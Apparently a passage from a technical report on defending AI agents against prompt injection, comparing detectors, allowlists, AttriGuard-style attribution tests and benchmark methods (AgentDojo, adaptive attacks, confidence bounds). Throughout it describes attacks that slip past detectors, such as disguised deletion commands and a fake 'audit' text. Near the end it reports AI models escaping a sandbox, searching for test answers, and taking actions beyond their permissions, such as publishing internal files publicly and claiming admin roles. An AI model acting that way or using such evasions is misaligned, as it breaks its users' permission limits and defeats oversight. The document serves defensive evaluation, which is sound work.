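| Classifier | Language | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | English | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI | Arabic | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ProtectAI | Kurdish | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | All three | 1.1–1.2% | 0% |

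Prompt Guard flagged 97.6% of Kurdish attacks, but it flagged harmless Kurdish texts just as often, so its flags did not help distinguish the two. Rassul and Rashid wrote the attacks themselves. Many are plain requests, such as one to transfer $500 to a given account, and Prompt Guard may do better on more typical attack phrases.

But an attacker doesn't need to use typical phrases. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text about welcoming a new colleague to Slack, which says that a protocol requires collecting the messages from all channels and sending them to an outside website for an audit. This text got past PromptArmor, a defense in which a language model finds and removes planted instructions. Companies do have protocols like this, so a detector strict enough to flag the text would probably also flag plenty of ordinary office mail. An invitation that merely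 gives the attacker's address as the supplier's contact contains no instruction to detect.

### Harmless wording, harmful effect

A filter that checks tool calls as text has a similar problem. In the calendar attack, the call that sends the mail contains an address and a genuine message from the bank, and none of the wording is threatening or illegal. The call is harmful because it sends that message to that address when the user didn't ask for that.

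The effect can also depend on facts that aren't in the call. Deleting a test volume at PocketOS would have been fairly routine, and a request to delete the production volume might not indicate that the volume holds customers' bookings.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) criticizes Llama Guard because its verdict on "rm -rf /", a command to delete everything on a computer, depends on the surrounding text and not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. Filters that match text can also miss disguised versions of the command, such as "r=rm; $r -rf /".

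AgentTrust undoes nine kinds of disguise before it applies 170 rules. It also checks for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of secrets, encoding it and posting the result to a website. If its model judge is unreachable, it flags the action for review instead of allowing it. AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, but Yang had patched the rules before that test, so the figure is weak evidence of how it handles commands the rules don't anticipate.

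The same output can be appropriate for one person and not for another. Breaking into a computer system is ordinary work for a security tester with a contract. According to Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5, such work differs from a crime in who does it and under what authorization. A text classifier cannot reliably establish either, so Anthropic expects to block this kind of work until it can limit access to people it knows.

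### Detectors on proposed actions

A detector that checks an agent's proposed actions can use evidence other than wording. Rassul and Rashid's system, AgentShield, adds three fake tools to the agent's list, including one called "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", and plants fake passwords and keys. No legitimate task needs these traps, so an agent that uses one has almost certainly been hijacked. The system also has a list of approved recipients, accounts and web addresses.

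AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that a GPT-4o-mini agent had obeyed. Its allowlist of approved values triggered 120 times in that test and its fake tools only 15 times, so most of the protection came from the allowlist. An attack that only emails an approved contact triggers none of the checks.

There were no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extends to 0.79%. If one run in 10,000 were attacked, a rate of 0.79% would mean 79 false alarms for every attack.

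*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns from logs of legitimate runs. It records which tools ran and where each argument came from, and a classifier compares new actions with these patterns. The system checks unclear cases against an allowlist of values from trusted sources and then, if necessary, uses a model to compare the action with the user's request. It blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. In effect, the system learns an allowlist, so nobody has to write one. One weakness is that the agent reports where its arguments came from, and Sequeira and colleagues don't fully trust those reports.

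### How AttriGuard tests a tool call

AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, is the most developed detector of this kind. It tests why the agent proposes a tool call. Normally the user's request is the reason for a call and tool results supply the details, but in an injection attack a tool result supplies the reason. When AttriGuard weakens any text in the tool results that sounds like a command, the agent should still propose the normal calls but drop the attacker's.

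He and colleagues define the control effect of outside content on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c).

Here p(c) is the probability that the model proposes the call after reading the real tool results. The other probability, p₀(c), applies to an ideal version of those results that still informs the model but no longer steers it. A large difference means that outside content drove the call. Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the step a second time and checks whether the call appears again:

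1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual, and AttriGuard holds them.
2. An auxiliary model rewrites the latest tool results. It turns structured data that resembles a tool call into plain sentences, and commands into reports. "You should send the report", for instance, becomes a remark about what the text recommends.
3. The agent's model receives the user's request, the agent's real past actions and the rewritten results, and proposes the next step again.
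4. AttriGuard compares the two sets of proposals. It blocks a held call if the second set doesn't use the same tool, and releases it if the tool and arguments match exactly. If only the tool matches, a judge model decides whether the held call still fits the user's request.
5. For a blocked call, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to continue with the user's task.

In the calendar attack, AttriGuard would turn the planted instruction into a statement that, according to the text, the bank's latest message should be forwarded. On the second run, the model has little reason to search the mailbox and will probably write only the summary. The held search call then has no match in the second run, so AttriGuard blocks it.

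The second run reuses the agent's real past actions because two independent runs would gradually diverge for harmless reasons. The agent keeps working with the original tool results because rewriting can lose details. When He and colleagues had the agent work only from rewritten results, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% normally.

They also varied how much the auxiliary model rewrites, using GPT-4.1-mini and one type of attack:

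| What the auxiliary model weakens | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 12.2% | 76.5% |
| Structured data and commands (default) | 0% | 70.6% |
| Structured data, commands and stated reasons | 0% | 67.6% |

Rewriting commands makes the decisive difference to security. Its effect on task completion is harder to judge, because the completion figures are all multiples of 1/34. This suggests a small set of tasks, so the last two rows may differ by a single task. Completion is more of a problem on long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass the test. With Llama 3.3 on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 calls, completion fell by roughly 20%.

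No fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 6.6% to 9.8% of cases, depending on the model. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker's text only mentioned that more information was available there, so it contained no command for AttriGuard's rewriting to weaken, and the agent looked up the information as part of its work.

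He and colleagues excluded cases where the user lets outside content fully determine an action, such as "complete the to-do list in this file". The attack on the order forecast, described in the section on fixed plans, is similar. The false address in the invitation is worded as a plain statement of fact, so it would probably survive the rewriting and appear in both runs, and AttriGuard would release the email.

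### Influence is not authority

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, question whether influence is the right thing to measure. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent has to look it up, so a tool result must influence the transfer, even though the user chose Alice. If planted text changes the recipient to Mallory, a tool result influences that transfer too, but only the transfer to Alice is authorized.

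Ahad and colleagues reconstructed a score that another defense, CausalArmor, uses to compare how strongly the user's request and the outside content each support a call. A lower score means the outside content supports the call more, which makes the call look more like an attack. In 24 constructed cases, they moved one necessary value, such as an account number, from the user's request to a legitimate tool result without changing the action.

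The score fell in all 24 cases, whether Llama or Gemma computed it. The average drop was 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Unauthorized actions scored lower than authorized ones that relied on a tool, but only by 0.53 points with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. On average, a harmless change in where the information came from lowered the score more than a real violation did.

This makes it hard to find a good threshold. When Ahad and colleagues set it to flag no authorized actions, the score missed 75% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. A threshold of zero with Gemma caught 44 of 48 unauthorized actions but also flagged 35 of 48 authorized ones.

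AttriGuard doesn't use this score, so those miss rates don't apply to it, but it had trouble with the same cases. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge model distinguished them to some extent, blocking 85% of the unauthorized calls it reviewed and 66% of the authorized ones. However, 57.5% of all the unauthorized calls matched the second run exactly, so AttriGuard released them without consulting the judge. It released only 29.2% of the authorized calls this way. Sending every call to the judge would prevent these automatic releases, but it would also stop a lot of legitimate work, because the judge blocks two-thirds of the authorized calls it reviews.

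AttriGuard did better when agents ran live on 14 tasks with a conflicting instruction in the outside content. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted 12 of 13 times. AttriGuard also blocked an authorized action nine times, and the agent never achieved the authorized result afterward. The live runs are a better guide to AttriGuard's protection than the 24 cases, which the researchers built to isolate one weakness, but the live runs covered only 14 tasks and one fixed instruction.

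Ahad and colleagues also found that AttriGuard could fail open. In the version they tested, if a block left the agent with only empty results, the next batch of calls could run unchecked. Of 168 consequential calls, 18 ran unchecked this way, and two of those had the unauthorized effect. A small code change fixed the flaw.

Influence is useful evidence that something has diverted the agent, but showing that the user authorized an action requires a record of what the user chose. For the transfer to Alice, a rule could require the account number to come from her entry in a trusted address book, much as ToolFence restricts where arguments may come from. A test like AttriGuard's makes more sense for the many calls that no such rule covers.

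### Catching harm after it happens

A reviewer who checks an agent's log afterward can see the whole session, including its results. The review doesn't hold up the user, so a company can use a slower and more accurate model for it. Anthropic lists offline monitoring as one of the layers that accompany Fable 5's classifiers. Fake tools also work well as traps here, because a call to one indicates that the agent has been hijacked even if its earlier calls looked normal. An administrator can then end the session and check what else the agent did.

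How much this helps depends on whether the effect is reversible:

| Effect | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|
| File edit under version control | Yes, from the earlier version |
| Changed database record | Usually, from a backup, though later changes may be lost |
| Deleted cloud storage | Only while the provider keeps a copy |
| Payment | Sometimes, if the bank or the recipient cooperates |
| Leaked password | No, but changing the password makes it useless |
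| Sent message | No |

Rollback means returning a system to a state saved before the agent acted. The agent must not be able to delete or overwrite the saved state. Version control, for example, offers less protection if the agent is allowed to force-push and overwrite the shared history. Rollback can't reverse what others have done in the meantime. If an agent sets a wrong price in a shop, restoring the old price doesn't cancel the orders customers have already placed.

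Trial execution avoids some of these problems by running the action on a copy first. For a script that changes files, a developer could set it up this way:

1. Copy the files the script needs.
2. Cut off the network, and replace tools such as mail with stand-ins that record requests without carrying them out.
3. Run the script and compare the files before and after.
4. If the changes are acceptable, apply those changes to the originals. Running the script again would be riskier, because it might behave differently the second time.

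If the script is first run in a copy of the environment, the checker doesn't have to predict what the script will do. If a disguised command deletes files, the checker can see that they are missing. But the trial shows only what happened in that one run, and a malicious script might detect the copy and do nothing harmful there.

Trials are also less informative when an action depends on other people's systems. A stand-in for a supplier's website can't return the supplier's real answer. In ToolEmu, a testing method that Yang mentions, a language model imitates the tools. This imitation can expose dangerous behavior before deployment without real effects, but it may differ from the real service. For the office assistant, a trial could check changes to a spreadsheet quite well, but for an email it could only show who would receive what. Something would still have to decide whether to send it.

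### What filters can do that gates can't

The strongest practical argument for filters is that people often use agents for work that nobody can specify in advance. Default-deny rules like ActGov's can block most of the ordinary work on unfamiliar tasks, while a filter would let most of it continue and intervene only when something looked wrong. A filter is often the better choice for a coding agent in a sandbox, where most mistakes are reversible.

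A broad filter can also be useful before a precise one exists. Anthropic says waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Instead, it released the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so people in other fields could use it while Anthropic improved the classifier.

Filters also cover harm that consists only of text. If a user asks for help making a weapon, the harm is in the answer, which a gate on tool calls can't stop. Nor can it stop an injection attack that only changes what the office assistant writes. Planted text might make the assistant misstate what an email says or include a phishing link in its summary of Thursday's event. AttriGuard and Agent-Sentry leave such attacks out of scope because they involve no tool call. A filter on the final message could catch the link before the user clicks it.

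## Measuring how often harmful actions get through

Almost every defense in the previous sections has a reported attack success rate near zero, usually measured by the people who built the defense. The tests used different models, attacks and ways of counting, so a developer choosing a check for the office assistant can't simply pick the one with the lowest rate. The developer first has to compare what each rate counts. A few researchers have also tested several defenses under the same conditions.

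### Choosing the denominator

Suppose that outsiders send the office assistant 1,000 calendar invitations with planted instructions. The model ignores 900 of them and tries to follow the other 100. The check stops 95 of the resulting emails, and five go out. The attack success rate is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. But the check had only 100 harmful emails to judge and let five through, which is 5%. The two figures are related:

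attack success rate = share of attacks the model follows × share of those that get past the check

0.5% = 10% × 5%

Now the developer switches to a more resistant model that tries to follow only ten of the invitations. The attack success rate drops to about 0.05%, although the check still lets through the same share of the attempted emails. The assistant's user cares about the attack success rate because it determines how many emails go out, but someone judging the check needs to know the share that gets past it. If a paper reports the attack success rate with and without a defense, dividing the rate with the defense by the rate without it gives a rough estimate of that share.

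A complete test has these steps:

1. Define each harmful outcome so that a program can detect it, such as the bank's message arriving in an outside mailbox.
2. Ask the agent directly to bring about each outcome, and drop the ones it can't manage.
3. Run ordinary tasks without any attack, once without the check and once with it, to get the benign utility of both.
4. Run a fixed set of attacks without the check.
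5. Run the same attacks with the check.
6. Let an attacker revise the attacks after each failure, and record how many tries each success took.
7. Make the checker crash or time out, and see whether harmful actions run.

Counting completed attacks gives a different result from counting suspicious calls. In the logs Shavit analyzed, 14.9% of the failed attacks included at least one call that served the attacker's goal. For example, an agent that searches the mailbox for the bank's message and then stops has done something wrong, but it hasn't leaked the message.

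Asking an agent directly to do a harmful task shows whether it is capable of the task. If it often fails even then, a low attack success rate doesn't show that a defense works. For this reason, He et al. tested Llama 3 8B, a small model, in only two of the four available environments. In the other two, it often failed at the harmful task even when the user requested it.

Few evaluations test a defense with a broken checker, though doing so can reverse the conclusion about whether the defense works. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of detectors that kept attack success on AgentDojo at 0.4% or less with five different agents. By default, the system lets text through when a check crashes or times out, so those figures hold only while the checks are working.

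Benign utility belongs beside every attack success rate because an agent that does nothing has a perfect security record.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the papers on defenses use AgentDojo, which simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank, with 11 to 28 tools each. In the version Shavit used, 40 of the 97 user tasks are in the office suite, 21 in Slack, 20 in travel and 16 in the bank. Each of the 629 security cases pairs a user task with a goal that an attacker might have. A travel task, for example, appears in seven cases, each with a different attacker goal.

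The agent calls tools to carry out the user's task, and one of the tool results contains the attacker's text. Afterward, a program looks for the tool calls that the attacker's goal requires and, where possible, inspects the final state of the mailbox or bank account. A similar program checks whether the agent completed the user's task. These checks produce three figures: the share of user tasks completed without an attack (benign utility), the share completed under attack, and the attack success rate.

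Two papers that both report "attack success on AgentDojo" may have measured different things. AgentDojo supplies the tasks and the attacker's goals, but researchers choose the wording of the attack, the model and sometimes the cases. To test their defense, AttriGuard, He et al. started with a version that had 96 user tasks and 944 cases. They removed 62 cases in which the harm would consist only of text or the user had left the decision to outside content. They disclose this, and a check on tool calls can't do much about either kind. AttriGuard stopped all of the remaining 882 attacks, but if the excluded attacks had been counted and had all succeeded, its attack success rate would have been almost 7%.

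### Eleven defenses on the same tasks

He et al. tested AttriGuard and ten other defenses on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using four fixed attack texts in all 882 cases. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool results, and Spotlighting marks those results as data. PI Detector, PIGuard, DataSentinel, MELON, Prompt Guard and PromptArmor are detectors. CaMeL and IPIGuard fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted content.

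| Defense | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success, average | Attack success, worst text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 33.0% |
| Sandwiching | 62.0% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 30.2% |
| Spotlighting | 56.5% | 41.6% | 18.3% | 35.9% |
| DataSentinel | 51.1% | 32.1% | 14.0% | 28.5% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.2% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| PI Detector | 32.6% | 15.6% | 3.6% | 10.2% |
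| PIGuard | 34.8% | 13.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| PromptArmor | 54.3% | 51.6% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| MELON | 54.3% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| IPIGuard | 73.9% | 66.6% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 52.3% | 0% | 0% |

The average attack success rate is misleading here. Without a defense, two of the four texts worked less than 2% of the time and the other two about 33% of the time, so the average of 16.9% describes none of them. He and colleagues suspect that the older texts were in the models' training data. Including those texts in the average makes a weak defense look better than it is, since an attacker would use a text that works. The last column is therefore more useful.

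PIGuard's results show why utility under attack needs its own column. The detector stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent then completed only 13.2% of the users' tasks. Somebody who wants to stop the office assistant from working could do so just by sending it suspicious invitations. (CaMeL's figure goes up under attack because tasks with more attacker goals count more often in that column, not because attacks help.)

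IPIGuard completed 73.9% of tasks with Gemini, so the 57.6% in the first row isn't a ceiling on utility. Part of the gain is unrelated to security. When a task involved time, Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time, which counted as a failure. IPIGuard plans the order of tool calls in advance, so the agent stopped to ask less often. IPIGuard had no such advantage with Llama 3.3 70B, completing 57.6% of tasks compared with 59.8% for the undefended agent.

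He and colleagues found something similar with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections. It completed 78.3% of ordinary tasks, largely because the training fixed many of the small formatting mistakes, such as a missing closing brace, that the original Llama often made in its tool calls. A developer whose agent already formats its calls properly shouldn't expect that gain.

A defense's security results don't carry over reliably between models. MELON's average attack success rate was 0.3% with Gemini and 10.5% with Llama. CaMeL and AttriGuard were the only defenses in the comparison with a 0% rate on both models.

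Each benign utility figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there are only 92 user tasks. That is small enough to distinguish CaMeL from IPIGuard, but not AttriGuard from an undefended agent. He and colleagues also designed AttriGuard, and people usually know best how to set up their own system. They used the recommended settings for the other defenses. CaMeL's perfect security score is more convincing than AttriGuard's because a competitor measured it.

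### A detector and a tool allowlist

Shavit has no stake in the next comparison, except that it made the paper's own audit look less impressive. AgentDojo comes with four simple defenses and published logs of live runs with GPT-4o. Shavit recomputed the results on the same 76 tasks that served to test the audit:

| Defense | Attack success | 95% interval | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 37.6–53.2% | 67.1% |
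| Marking tool results as data | 40.2% | 32.4–47.1% | 69.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 18.9–31.4% | 82.9% |
| Injection detector | 7.9% | 4.8–11.4% | 42.1% |
| Tool allowlist chosen by a model | 6.5% | 4.0–9.3% | 69.7% |

For the allowlist, a model reads the user's task before the agent starts and chooses the relevant tools, and the agent can use only those. The detector and the allowlist are about equally secure, since their intervals overlap almost completely. But the agent completed 53 of the 76 ordinary tasks with the allowlist and only 32 with the detector.

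A detector of this kind reduced utility by 25 percentage points in both studies, although they used different models, tasks and attack texts. Because the results agree so closely, the loss probably comes from the detector's false alarms rather than a peculiarity of one test.

Even a perfectly chosen allowlist can't stop an attack that uses only tools the user's task also needs, such as one that changes the recipient of an email. He et al. say this makes such attacks harder to defend against. Attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with the defense and 45.7% without it, which suggests that about one in seven otherwise successful attacks got through. That share would probably rise on a benchmark with more attacks that use only the tools the task needs.

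Papers also use the same name for different defenses, so developers should check what each one means. Liang and colleagues tested another "tool filter", which blocks risky tools that write or send, whatever the task. On 250 AgentDojo cases, attacks still succeeded 5.6% to 11.6% of the time, depending on the agent. The filter wrongly blocked 21.6% of harmless cases with one agent and none with the other four.

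### When the attacker can try again

A fixed attack is text written before the test, without knowledge of the defense. Real attackers can try again if their first attempt fails. He et al. therefore took 61 of their AgentDojo cases and gave an automated attacker up to 200 tries at each. The attacker received information about how the defense worked and what it had blocked.

| Model and defense | Fixed attack | Up to 200 adaptive tries | Up to 500 adaptive tries |
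|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Gemini, PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| Gemini, MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini, AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Llama, PIGuard | 0% | 55.7% | – |
| Llama, PromptArmor | 0% | 41.0% | – |
| Llama, MetaSecAlign | 1.6% | 24.6% | – |
| Llama, AttriGuard | 0% | 9.8% | – |

On Gemini, three detectors allowed between 0% and 5% of the fixed attacks but between 30% and 82% of the adaptive ones. PromptArmor and MELON both allowed 0% of the fixed attacks, yet the adaptive attacker broke MELON in 50 of the 61 cases and PromptArmor in 18. A developer who had seen only the fixed results would have had no reason to prefer either one.

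The columns aren't directly comparable, however, because a fixed attack gets one try per case, whereas an adaptive attack counts as successful if any of its 200 tries succeeds. Some of the increase could come from repetition alone. Running the fixed attack 200 times as well would control for this. Repetition probably explains little of the increase in this test, because He and colleagues set the models to respond as predictably as possible, so the same text should usually get the same response.

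Successful attacks didn't need many tries. On Gemini, half of the successes against MELON took about ten tries or fewer, and half of those against PromptArmor took about 21 or fewer. The median against AttriGuard was 6.5, but only four attacks succeeded. These medians leave out the cases the attacker never broke, so they don't measure how hard a defense is to break. But they do suggest that an attacker who can send a few dozen emails has a good chance against some of these detectors.

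With only 61 cases, neither rate is precise, but the difference between them is real. The 95% interval is about 2% to 16% for AttriGuard on Gemini and about 18% to 43% for PromptArmor. He and colleagues also ran AttriGuard at a stricter setting for this test than in the main comparison, so its 6.6% rate and its 67.4% benign utility come from different settings. AttriGuard may well complete fewer tasks at the stricter one.

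The adaptive test did not include CaMeL or IPIGuard. CaMeL's protection against added actions doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text, so repeated attempts shouldn't help much in adding actions, though they might help corrupt a value the plan uses. IPIGuard's protection is more doubtful, because an attacker can keep adjusting the text its model reads while filling in arguments. Anyone who chooses IPIGuard for its 74% utility is relying on a security figure measured only against fixed attacks.

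He and colleagues consider their attacker unrealistically strong, and they have a point, since an outsider who emails the office assistant normally doesn't see which of its tool calls a check has blocked. But if anyone can buy the product, an attacker can buy it too and practice on it, so the adaptive figure seems the better guide.

### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned and published the test but had not seen the 72 scenarios beforehand. In each one, a successful attack would have done something irreversible, such as sending out private data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs ran every scenario ten times on each model, for a total of 720 tries per model.

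| Model | Mode | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | No permission checks | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

This result is much better evidence about the models than about auto mode, though Anthropic presents it as evidence for auto mode. Without permission checks, the Claude models followed about one attack in 1,100, which is two successes in 2,160 tries if the average covers three models with 720 tries each. Auto mode could prevent at most those two, and the difference between two and zero could easily be chance.

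For Codex, the test is more informative about the protection around the model. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access, so roughly 30% of the attacks that would have succeeded under Full Access still succeeded with auto-review. The reduction can't be attributed to the reviewer alone, because Full Access also removes the sandbox.

The attacks were tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't in the test, and weren't adapted to the models that were. This could have affected the comparison in either direction. Texts that work on one Claude model may transfer better to its successors than to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic has also had time to train those successors on the weaknesses of Opus 4.7. Tuning the attacks separately for each model would be fairer and would probably produce higher rates.

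Trajectory Labs connected both products to its own browser tool, so the safeguards in each company's browser extension were not tested. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### What zero successes can prove

If each try succeeds with probability p, the probability of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with zero successes in 720 tries, set this probability to 5%:

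(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42%

So a model with a true rate of 0.4% could plausibly have had a perfect score. The approximation 3/n gives the same result here and also shows how large a test needs to be. A tester needs about 3,000 tries without a success to establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 30,000 to establish that it is below 0.01%.

The calculation assumes independent tries, but those in the Trajectory Labs test aren't fully independent, because all ten tries at a scenario use the same attack on the same task. If all ten always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 independent tries, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The correct upper limit is somewhere between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much the outcomes vary within a scenario. Shavit accounted for this problem by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs, which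 is why the interval for the undefended agent in that comparison is as wide as 37.6% to 53.2%, despite several hundred runs.

Even the wider interval applies only to attacks like those in the test. Repeating the 72 scenarios any number of times would not show how the model responds to a new kind of attack.

### From one try to a hundred

A low rate per try can become a substantial rate for a persistent attacker. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.7 had an attack success rate of roughly 0.1% for single tries and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive tries, according to Anthropic. If every try had an independent 0.1% chance, the rate after 100 tries would be

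1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The observed rate is lower, even though an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who repeats the same attack. Rounding may explain this, since a true rate of 0.06% per try would also round to roughly 0.1%, and would give about a 5.8% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

Another explanation is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose that 8% of them have a 1.25% chance of being broken per try, and that the other 92% never fail. The average chance per try is again 0.1%, but 100 tries now break only 5.7% of the scenarios, because many of the successes fall on scenarios that the attacker has already broken. For the same average chance per try, scenarios with unequal chances always produce a lower rate after many tries than scenarios with equal chances.

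VentureBeat summarized one such test from Anthropic's system card of February 2026, in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have reached 79% after eight tries and practically 100% after 200. The actual rate after 200 tries was 78.6%, so about a fifth of the scenarios apparently withstood every attempt. Knowing which scenarios those were would be more useful to a developer than knowing the average.

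With safeguards, the rate after 200 tries was 57.1%, which matches 8 out of 14. The rate without safeguards matches 11 out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the safeguards made a difference in three of them, which is too few to judge their value.

An attacker can also spread the tries over many victims. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who sends one email to each of 1,000 similar assistants has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company that sells the assistant to all 1,000 owners therefore can't ignore a 0.1% risk, even though a single owner may reasonably do so.

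### Current models on newer tests

Prompt injections have been succeeding less often, at least on the tests that companies choose to publish. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the lowest rate so far on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, attacks typed into the chat rarely succeeded, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which are the kind that matters for an agent, succeeded more often.

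On LivePI, a newer benchmark, the rates were still high in May 2026. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard, lists five models without added defenses:

| Model | Attack success on LivePI |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% |

These models are from early 2026, and later ones may do better. But even for Opus 4.6 alone, published injection success rates range from zero in 200 tries in the coding test that VentureBeat describes to 10.7% in LivePI and 17.8% for single tries through a graphical interface. The rate depends on what the agent reads, what it can do and who wrote the attacks, so the developer of the office assistant should look for a test with mail and calendar tools rather than the lowest figure in a system card.

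### Testing a gate when the model resists

In Shavit's live pilot, GPT-5.2 followed none of the planted instructions in 20 runs. By itself, this is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is safe, because zero successes in 20 tries are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 14%, and the pilot covered only ten tasks with one fixed attack text. It is much better evidence that this attack on this benchmark can no longer measure what a gate adds, a problem that anyone who tests defenses will now meet.

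The attack success rate is the share of attacks the model follows multiplied by the share of those that the check lets through. If the model follows almost none of the attacks, the rate is close to zero no matter how well the check works. A company could therefore add a check that approves everything and still report an attack success rate of 0%.

AgentDojo also makes some filters look better than they are. Liang and colleagues gave five agents a simple judge, a single model call that classifies text as an attack or not. The judge cut attack success on their AgentDojo cases from 6.8–16.8% to 0.4% or less, with no false alarms. On SafeClawBench, which puts the attack into the user's own prompt, the same judge let 18–24% of attacks through. Only one of the five agents received AgentDojo's planted text through its tools in the normal way, which further weakens the AgentDojo figures. The researchers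 put the text in the prompt for the other four.

One solution is to give the gate harmful calls directly, so that the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists hijacking. The tester takes logs of ordinary sessions, inserts calls that a hijacked agent might make, and measures what share of them the gate releases. Shavit did a version of this by replaying old GPT-4o runs, and Anthropic did another by giving auto mode's classifier 1,053 dangerous commands. The disadvantage is that the tester has to invent the harmful calls or take them from an older model, and a future hijacked agent may behave differently.

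A gate can be worth having even if the current model has never failed a test, because it protects against new attacks and against failures if the developer switches to a cheaper, weaker model. Assessing that protection requires measuring the gate's own bypass rate, since the combined attack success rate doesn't show how well the gate works when the model resists every test attack.

### Harm without an attacker

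As models get better at resisting planted instructions, overeager actions make up more of the remaining risk, because they don't depend on such instructions. More capable models may also be more likely to take some overeager actions. Anthropic observes that these models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions. Its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

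Auto mode has stopped several such actions inside Anthropic. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another case, the user asked for read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control. During a long session, Claude also tried to shut down processes on about 2,000 machine instances and make deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. None of these cases involved an attacker, so an injection benchmark would not have included them.

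A test for overeager actions has no attacks to use as a denominator, so a developer can instead count harmful actions per session or per million tool calls. But somebody has to decide whether the user had authorized each action. Such actions are also rare and hard to produce on demand. Anthropic's published catch rate of 83% is based on only 52 cases.

As a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a month, 1 in 10,000 of them is overeager, and the gate misses 17% of the overeager calls. Then 17 harmful actions get through each month. Suppose the agents also read 1,000 planted instructions a month, each from an attacker who tries once, and the model follows 0.1% of them. That results in one hijacked agent a month before the gate blocks anything.

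The order reverses if the attackers are persistent. If a thousand attackers made 100 adaptive tries each, and 5% to 6% of the attackers succeeded, as with Opus 4.7, they would hijack 50 to 60 agents before the gate acted. The hijacked agents' actions would probably also be worse on average, because an attacker picks the most damaging action available, while an overeager agent is still working on the user's task. An assistant that reads mail from anyone is exposed to such attackers, so its developer has good reason to prioritize adaptive injection tests. For a coding agent that works only on a company's own files, tests of overeager actions are more urgent.

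## Counting delay, wrong blocks and missed harm

A bypass rate measures how much harm a check lets through, but the office assistant's developer needs more than that to decide whether the check is worth having. Checks also take time, and most of them stop some legitimate work. Measurements so far don't show that default-deny causes more delay than other approaches, even though it holds every action back. The effect of a wrong block depends largely on what the agent can do afterwards.

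### How long the checks take

In the intent-graph audit, a model writes a plan for the task and ordinary code compares each call with it. Shavit timed both steps, along with the reviews in which a second model reconsiders the calls that the code has flagged:

| Step | Median time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Check one call with coded rules | 5.7 microseconds | Every call |
| Write the plan | 3.6 seconds | Once per task |
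| Review a flagged call with a reasoning model | 3.6 seconds | Every flagged call |

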